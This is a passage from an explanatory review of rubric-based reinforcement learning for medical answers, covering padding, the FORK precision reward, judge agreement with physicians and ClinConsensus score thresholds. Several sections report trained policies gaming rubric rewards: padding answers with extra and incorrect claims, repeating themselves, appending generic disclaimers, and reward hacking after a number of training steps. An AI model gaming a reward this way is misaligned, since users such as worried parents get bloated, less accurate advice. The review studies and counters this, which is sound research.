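HealthBench is less one-sided, putting 76.1% of its weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. Some imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could mislead.

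The largest gain was in safety warnings and disclaimers, which include advice to consult a healthcare provider. This is encouraging for referrals, but a policy can meet many such criteria by ending every answer with the same sentence. A parent who reads "Always consult a healthcare professional" won't learn from it that a six-week-old with a fever needs to be seen today.

### Judges with and without the rubric

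Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer by having their panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the medical prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

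| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Even without a rubric, then, the judges thought the trained policy left out less. They preferred the untrained model because the trained policy's answers were worse in other ways. Judge errors during training added to these problems but don't fully explain them. In medicine, the overall rating fell more than twice as far when the weak judge had provided the training reward.

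The instructions for the rubric-free comparison may have contributed to the result, because they required judges to score a shorter, fully accurate answer above one that lists many items but gets several wrong. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training had produced. No clinicians took part in the comparison.

Mahmoud and colleagues note that the smaller changes on HealthBench fit its more balanced criteria. But those criteria can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings, because the policy was the same one, trained on RubricHub's criteria, and the judges gave these ratings without seeing HealthBench's. The kinds of questions in HealthBench are a more likely explanation.

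The result may not extend to other subjects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports similar rubric-free comparisons for policies trained with a weighted sum. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained policy, while the other preferred the untrained model about 90% of the time. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained policy more often.

### More claims and more mistakes

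During training, the average answer in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see how length and errors changed with the rubric score, the researchers compared answers to the same question from different points in training. Comparing answers to different questions can hide the effect of training, because hard questions tend to produce both low scores and many errors.

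Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect hardly varied with the presence-based score (−0.01), which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims. Meeting more absence-based criteria had no clear relationship with length.

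Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the padding or the errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes a similar reversal to the weighted sum. Both explanations could be right, because a weighted sum of mostly presence-based criteria adds points for each extra item and rarely deducts any for padding.

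### True statements can be padding too

A length penalty could discourage padding, but it lowers the score equally for needed and unneeded text. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reduces the risk of penalizing needed text by giving a bonus for brevity only when rubric scores in the group of answers are already high. Another approach is to reward precision, so that only the wrong kind of statement lowers the score, though the effect then depends on which statements count as wrong.

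In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) combine precision and recall in their reward. Precision is the share of claims in a clinical note that the consultation supports, and recall measures how complete the note is. Training raised precision from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. But precision doesn't penalize every unneeded statement, because small talk from the consultation would also count as supported.

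The same problem arises when precision measures only truth. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses this reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that are true. The constants λ and μ weight detail and the judge's preference, respectively. Suppose every statement in C and D is a single true claim. The first term is then 20/21 = 0.95 for C and 8/9 = 0.89 for D, and the second term is also larger for C. D can win only if the judge's preference outweighs C's advantage on both terms.

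*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward of this form with a smaller training budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on one test and 2.8 on another, about a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed. The smaller budget may explain much of the difference, but the result is a reason to be cautious about similar rewards whose gains nobody has replicated.

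### How FORK decides what is needed

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, propose a reward called FORK, which requires each statement to be needed as well as true. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into statements of about one sentence each. It discards greetings, headings and phrases that only connect one part to the next.
2. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, which gives the usual coverage score.
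3. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge identifies the statements that help to meet it. The criterion has one point of credit to divide equally among them, so four statements that serve the same criterion get 0.25 each. A statement that serves several criteria adds up its shares.
4. The judge sets a threshold for the answer, and statements with less credit count as unnecessary. The threshold can be low if the question calls for a long list, but it is always above zero. The judge's instructions also tell it to remove statements that only repeat earlier ones.
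5. The judge separately checks whether each statement is correct. One false claim makes the whole statement incorrect.
6. Precision is the share of statements that are both necessary and correct.

The credit system replaces a simpler method in which the judge decides directly whether a statement is needed. Ryu and colleagues compared possible training judges with a panel of stronger models and found that these direct decisions were often unreliable. The judge they chose had a correlation with the panel of 0.53 for necessity, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

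Suppose D contains one statement telling the parent to have the baby seen today, four about danger signs, one about feeding and two that serve no criterion. The referral and the feeding advice each get a credit of 1, each danger sign gets 0.25, and the other two statements get 0. With a threshold of 0.25, six of the eight statements count as necessary. If all six are correct, precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

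The weights play no part in this calculation, so the feeding advice gets as much credit as the referral. They matter only for coverage. FORK then combines the two scores:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

The reward is the F-beta score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Values of β above 1 give more weight to coverage, and values below 1 give more to precision. When β = 1, the reward is the F1 score, which is low whenever precision or coverage is low.

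### Padding and omission in the parent's answers

The next table applies the formula to C, D and S with β = 1. It measures coverage against the 10 points for positive criteria and treats the feeding advice as the only needed statement in S. The advantages are for a GRPO group made up of these three answers.

| Answer | Coverage | Precision | FORK reward | Advantage with coverage alone | Advantage with FORK |
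|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (padded) | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.33 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 | +0.23 | +0.34 |
| S (keep feeding only) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.57 | −0.32 |

C loses because of its padding and S because of its omissions. If training rewarded coverage alone, it would encourage both C and D, and C more strongly. With FORK, it would encourage only D.

Replacing the harmonic mean with a simple average would raise S's reward to 0.30, because its precision would partly make up for its low coverage. When Ryu and colleagues trained a policy with the simple average, it reached 26.2% coverage, compared with 32.5% for the policy trained with the F1 score, and its precision was only slightly higher.

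FORK doesn't solve every problem that weighted sums have. B consists only of the referral, so its coverage is 0.5, its precision is 1 and its reward is 0.67. A leaves out the referral but gets the same reward if every statement in it is needed and correct.

### What FORK changed in training

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers and also compared them, without a rubric, with the untrained model's answers. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer.

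| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Two universal criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
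| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, win rates rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on RubricHub and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, compared with the original coverage reward. But in the detailed results, the 10.6% and 22.1% belong to OnlineRubrics, the best of the coverage-based alternatives. The standard coverage reward had win rates of 3.1% on RubricHub and 7.1% on HealthBench.

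That baseline was also unusually poor. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical dataset with a strong judge, GPT-5.4 preferred the untrained model on 73% of prompts, so the trained policy did much better than 3.1%. Ryu and colleagues published an example in which the policy trained for coverage answered a question about an allergic cough, signed off with "Stay well!" and then answered the question again, more than once. Some of FORK's gain may come from preventing this repetition.

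In one example from the science experiment, padding introduced an error. The policy trained for coverage correctly calculated the work done by a force as 2π, but then added a verification step in which it wrongly called the force conservative. That would make the work zero, so the policy had to explain away the contradiction.

Putting more weight on absence-based criteria partly tests the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues suggested. A language model raised the weights of the existing absence-based criteria, but the answers stayed almost as long and precision didn't improve, which suggests that the imbalance in weights isn't the whole problem. In the parent's rubric, a heavier penalty in r5 wouldn't lower C's score, because C doesn't give a dose and no criterion penalizes its unneeded statements.

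The two universal criteria required every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. They too had little effect on precision, perhaps because they were only two items in a long rubric. FORK instead makes precision one of the two parts of the reward, so points for coverage can't easily make up for padding.

The overall preference reward had a judge compare each answer with the untrained model's, considering coverage, accuracy and necessity. It produced win rates close to FORK's, but coverage was 5 percentage points lower, so FORK's main advantage was that its answers left out less.

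With β = 1, FORK's coverage was about 3 points below that of the standard reward. Raising β to 1.25 brought coverage to 35.8%, and the answers were still less than half as long as those produced with the standard reward. Raising β to 2 lowered precision further without improving coverage.

FORK mostly prevented the loss of accuracy but did not make the policy more accurate than it was before training. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of its answers at 4.81 out of 7 after training with FORK, compared with 4.90 before training and 3.77 after training with the standard reward. Completeness rose from 4.83 before training to 5.73 with FORK.

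### When the rubric doesn't mention a needed statement

FORK treats a statement as needed only if it helps meet a rubric criterion. A referral that the rubric doesn't mention has no effect on a coverage reward, but it lowers precision under FORK.

The next table shows how D's reward changes when the policy deletes the sentence containing the referral. It uses the same eight statements and β = 1.

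| Reward | D with the referral | D without the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, full rubric | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| FORK, full rubric | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Coverage, rubric without r1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FORK, rubric without r1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With the full rubric, both rewards encourage the policy to keep the referral. If r1 is missing from the rubric, the coverage reward doesn't depend on the referral, while FORK encourages the policy to delete it. Training could therefore remove a referral that the policy used to include.

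Ryu and colleagues didn't test this directly. They removed statements from 40 answers, starting with those that FORK classified as unnecessary, and found that coverage barely fell until 40% of the statements were gone. But they measured coverage with the same rubric that had determined which statements were necessary, so removing a referral that wasn't in the rubric wouldn't have lowered the measured coverage.

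Tests with other rubrics provide indirect evidence, because those rubrics may include needed items that the training rubrics lack. HealthBench showed little sign of a loss, with coverage of 25.2% for FORK and 25.9% for the standard reward. The science policy, trained with β = 1.25, covered 1 point less than the standard reward's policy on RubricHub's test questions but 5.5 points less on ResearchQA (58.9% compared with 64.4%). Some of the missing content may have been needed, although ResearchQA also rewards details that many readers could do without.

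The ratings made without a rubric are more reassuring. FORK's answers scored higher than those from the model trained with the standard reward, both on completeness (5.73 compared with 5.34) and on safety (6.06 compared with 4.98). If FORK often removed needed advice, these ratings should have been lower. But they are averages over many questions, so a few serious omissions could have little effect on them, and GPT-5.4 may not detect a missing referral unless a criterion mentions it.

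One variant that Ryu and colleagues tested could avoid the problem. Its judge reads the rubric but decides for itself whether a concise, well-written answer would have included each statement. It could therefore accept a referral that the rubric doesn't mention, if it recognizes that the baby needs one. This variant had a win rate of 44.0% on RubricHub and 63.4% on HealthBench, well below FORK's 68.0% and 74.1%. Its answers were also about 800 characters longer, so protecting against gaps in the rubric this way may lead to more padding.

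Another option is partial credit. Ryu and colleagues mention a reward for video captions that gives reduced credit to details that the video supports but the reference list doesn't contain. A medical version could give reduced credit to correct statements that no criterion mentions, so an unlisted referral would lower precision less. True but unneeded statements would also be penalized less, unless the judge could tell them apart from useful ones.

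A direct test would be to remove the referral criterion from some of the training rubrics, train one policy with coverage and another with FORK, and count how often each still tells the patient to see a doctor.

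## Calibrating the score against expert judgement

Under the deduction formula, A and B both score 0.5, but few doctors would call them equally complete, because only B tells the parent to have the baby seen. If the score were calibrated, experts would consider any two answers with the same score equally complete. This requires the judge to agree with experts on each criterion and the weights to reflect the experts' priorities. Someone also has to work out what score is good enough.

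### Agreement on single criteria

Researchers often measure agreement with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal importance:

F1 for "met" = 2 × (both say met) / (2 × (both say met) + disagreements)

F1 for "not met" = 2 × (both say not met) / (2 × (both say not met) + disagreements)

macro-F1 = the average of the two

Macro-F1 suits omissions better than the share of matching verdicts. Suppose physicians read 100 answers and find a referral in 90. A judge that always returns "met" agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all ten omissions, and its macro-F1 is 0.47. A judge that catches five of the omissions and wrongly marks five referrals as missing also agrees 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.72.

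In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades on 3,000 answers, using HealthBench's consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, while the physicians agreed with one another at only 0.681. A judge can agree with physicians more than they agree with one another if it tends to give the verdict most of them would give. However, the comparison covers only criteria shared across conversations. When the researchers later used GPT-4.1 as their judge, 85% of the criteria it applied were each written for a single conversation.

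Mahmoud and colleagues tested their judges against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each of medicine and science. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and the strong training judge scored about 80. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.707, because the test used different rubrics, only positive criteria, and answers from the much older GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

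The weak judge's agreement score in medicine was only about four points below the strong judge's, but it gave far more undeserved credit during training, as described earlier. A good agreement score on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't guarantee a safe reward.

Physicians also disagree about what counts as missing. For ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers. It was often low when an answer was broadly sensible but left emergency thresholds, limits on medicines or follow-up plans implicit.

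In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview that included cardiovascular warning signs. Agreement between the two groups, measured by macro-F1, was 0.25 on this answer, compared with 0.92 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. Many of the disputed criteria called for specific guidance, such as when to seek emergency care, and the groups disagreed about whether general advice was enough. Mahmoud and colleagues had classed "treating implied content as stated" as a judge's mistake, but doctors may also disagree about some of the cases they counted as mistakes.

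A judge can also be consistently too strict. GPT-5.1, the main judge for ClinConsensus, marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its macro-F1 against the two groups' verdicts was 0.844 and 0.808, compared with 0.779 and 0.738 for GPT-5.1. Strictness that affects every answer equally would do little harm in GRPO, which only compares answers with one another, but it matters when an answer must reach a fixed score to pass.

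### How much of a health score rests on referrals

Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries shown above search results. They submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and got 3,474 usable overviews. These earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than false statements. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the researchers note that HealthBench's rubrics were developed for slightly longer answers.

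On 413 emergency questions, 94.9% of the overviews referred the user with appropriate urgency. To see how much referrals contributed to the combined score for accuracy and completeness, the researchers recalculated it without any criteria about seeking or referring to care. They had sorted the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do.

| Risk of the question | All criteria | Without referral criteria |
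|---|---|---|
| High | 52.4% | 35.9% |
| Medium | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Low | 26.7% | 22.5% |

The overviews seemed to do best on the riskiest questions, but only because of the referrals, without which the high-risk group fell below the medium-risk group. Many of the high-risk answers may have resembled B, with the most important advice and little else. Referrals may still deserve their weight, because in an emergency a referral can matter more than everything else in the answer. But the 52.4% alone doesn't show whether the answers are fairly complete throughout or contain one valuable item.

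The size of the fall is approximate. The researchers identified referral criteria by keywords, so they may have removed some that also required other content. They also dropped 247 overviews that had no criteria left, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same questions.

The mix of criteria distorts comparisons between questions too. The overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of those specific to one conversation. Questions with two or three criteria averaged 76.7%, perhaps because more than half of their criteria were consensus ones. Questions with eight or more criteria averaged 35.7%. The same percentage can therefore reflect different degrees of completeness on different rubrics.

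### Difficulty, discrimination and priority

A weight is meant to express how much an item should count. Yazdani and colleagues replace weights with estimates of how much each verdict reveals about an answer's overall quality. The estimates rest on two numbers from the formula given earlier, each criterion's difficulty b and its sharpness a, known as discrimination. The method works as follows:

1. A small neural network reads the question and the text of a criterion, and predicts a and b.
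2. A judge decides which criteria each of the policy's eight answers meets.
3. For each answer, the method finds the quality z that best explains all the verdicts together. This z is the reward.
4. The network adjusts its predictions of a and b to fit the new verdicts, so a criterion counts as easier once the policy has learned to meet it.

The third step looks for the z that makes this product as large as possible:

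prior(z) × product over all criteria of (P if met, 1 − P if not met), where P = Φ(a × (z − b))

The prior is a bell curve centred on zero, which keeps z from becoming extreme when an answer meets every criterion or none. Under this model, meeting a hard criterion is strong evidence of quality, and missing an easy one is strong evidence against it. Missing a hard criterion or meeting an easy one is only weak evidence.

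The next table applies this to the parent's four positive criteria. It sets every a and the prior variance to 1, and the difficulty of every item except the referral to 0.

| How often an average answer includes the referral | A (no referral) | A with the referral added | B (referral only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (b = −2) | 0.01 | 0.94 | −0.83 |
| 50% (b = 0) | 0.47 | 1.06 | −0.47 |
| 2% (b = 2) | 0.83 | 1.52 | −0.01 |

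Adding the referral always raises the reward, so the policy has an incentive to include it. But the formula contains no weights, so A always scores above B even though the rubric's weights make them equal. A also scores higher when referrals are rare. If the policy usually omits referrals, the model treats the referral as a hard item and barely lowers the score of an answer that leaves it out, though a doctor would see this pattern of omission as a serious fault.

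Ignoring the weights in training didn't lower the weighted score. With Qwen3.5-4B, the average share of available points across four datasets was 75.5% with this method and 73.8% with the weighted sum. In medicine, a version that kept the network's estimates fixed met 70.1% of the criteria, compared with 67.7% for the weighted sum. The answers were shorter for every combination of dataset and policy, so longer answers don't explain the gain. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, which the policies had not trained on, the average gain was only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

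Yazdani and colleagues also use the estimates to judge fewer criteria, starting with those whose verdicts are hardest to predict. Judging only half the criteria this way gave average scores within 0.1 points of the weighted sum from judging all of them. However, this method can miss omissions. If nearly every answer refers the baby to a doctor, the verdict on r1 is easy to predict, so the judge may never check r1 for the one answer that doesn't.

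### Telling very good answers apart

Calibration matters most near the top of the scale. In the idealised theory of training used earlier, the probability of an answer grows in proportion to e^(reward / β). With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gains 148 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this to calculate how good the trained policy's answers will be:

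expected quality = ∫ q(u) × e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here u is the reward and q(u) is the true quality of answers that earn it. Because the exponential term grows quickly, the result depends mostly on q(u) near u = 1. A reward that correctly ranks only the best 10% of answers can come close to the ideal result, while one that misranks the best answers eventually makes the policy worse.

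Giving a near-top score to an answer that lacks a referral is therefore the most serious kind of error. Answers A and B have the same score but are not equally good. The theory simplifies this problem by treating all answers with the same reward as equally good.

To make rubrics better at telling strong answers apart, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers to the same question and turn the differences into new or more precise criteria. The full version repeated this four times, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. The first two columns of results show how often a rubric picked the answer that a judge model preferred, counting ties as errors. The last two show results from training on health questions, with win rates measured against the finished Qwen3-8B model.

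| Rubric | Pairs of strong answers | Pairs of weak answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| After one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| After one pair of very good answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| After four pairs of very good answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| After four pairs from several models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

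The comparisons helped most where the initial rubric was weakest. They also delayed reward hacking. The policy's win rate began to fall after about 60 training steps with the initial rubric, and after about 160 with the rubric in the last row.

Even the best rubrics picked the preferred strong answer less than half the time, partly because many strong answers may have tied. A language model judged which answer was better and which differences mattered. The method therefore makes scores more discriminating but calibrates them to a model's judgement of excellence. The improvement on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, is the best sign that the model's judgement overlaps with that of experts.

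### A threshold set by physicians

None of this establishes what score is good enough. ClinConsensus tries to, by giving no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of a case's 30 criteria:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than 10

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 criteria gets no credit, one that meets 10 gets 4.8%, and one that meets 15 gets 28.6%. Only an answer that meets all 30 gets full credit. A model's score is its average credit over the benchmark's 2,500 cases.

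To set the threshold, Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading Chinese hospitals write answers to 285 of the cases, and had other physicians grade them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, and the researchers rounded this to 10 for the threshold. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would fall below the threshold and get no credit.

The ClinConsensus threshold is hard to interpret as a minimum standard. It is the average score of all the physicians' answers, whether or not a colleague would have found them acceptable. It therefore reflects how much physicians tend to write down, which may be less than a patient needs to know. Zheng and colleagues compare their approach to methods for setting pass marks in medical exams, but in one of those methods, examiners first identify candidates whose performance is just acceptable, then base the pass mark on those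 candidates' scores.

The models also faced a higher bar than the physicians had, because different judges graded the two sets of answers. Physicians graded the answers that set the threshold, while GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers and credited only about 70% as many criteria as physicians did. If that ratio also holds for physicians' answers, an answer that physicians credited with 10 criteria would get about 7 from GPT-5.1.

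### What the threshold changed

The 11 models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their threshold scores were only 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this gap follows from the scoring formula. GPT-5.2, the best model, met 15.6 criteria on average. An answer that meets 15.6 criteria is well above the threshold but earns only 31.4% to 31.6% credit, close to GPT-5.2's actual score of 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that many answers meet scattered criteria without reaching the threshold. The models rank in the same order by threshold score as by number of criteria met.

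Case selection also partly explains the low scores. The researchers excluded cases on which three earlier models together met more than half of the criteria, so the remaining cases are harder than a typical set.

The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and clear communication, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of a particular case. About 9% of the answers met 8 or 9 criteria, just short of the threshold of 10, and 80% of the criteria they missed were specific to the case. In 160 cases, no model reached the threshold. In one of these, about a cancer patient whose immunotherapy might have inflamed the lungs, every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps.

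### One missing item among thirty

A count can detect that an answer lacks many things, as in the immunotherapy case, but it can't reliably detect that an answer lacks one essential thing. Above the threshold, each missing criterion lowers the credit by the same 4.8 percentage points. If the parent's question had 30 criteria, an answer that met all of them except the referral would get 95.2%. An answer that met nine criteria, including the referral, would get nothing, while one that met ten minor criteria would get 4.8%.

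Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an omission is, and they don't present 10 as a threshold for clinical safety. Missing emergency advice was a recurring fault in the low-scoring answers they reviewed. A low score can therefore be a useful warning, but a high score doesn't show that an answer includes the essential advice.

Catching a single missing essential item requires a separate rule, such as the veto described earlier, and experts would have to decide which items the rule covers. Raising the threshold can't replace this rule. An answer could meet 29 of the 30 criteria and still leave out the referral. Only a threshold of 30 would guarantee that the referral is included, and the physicians' own answers met about 10 criteria.
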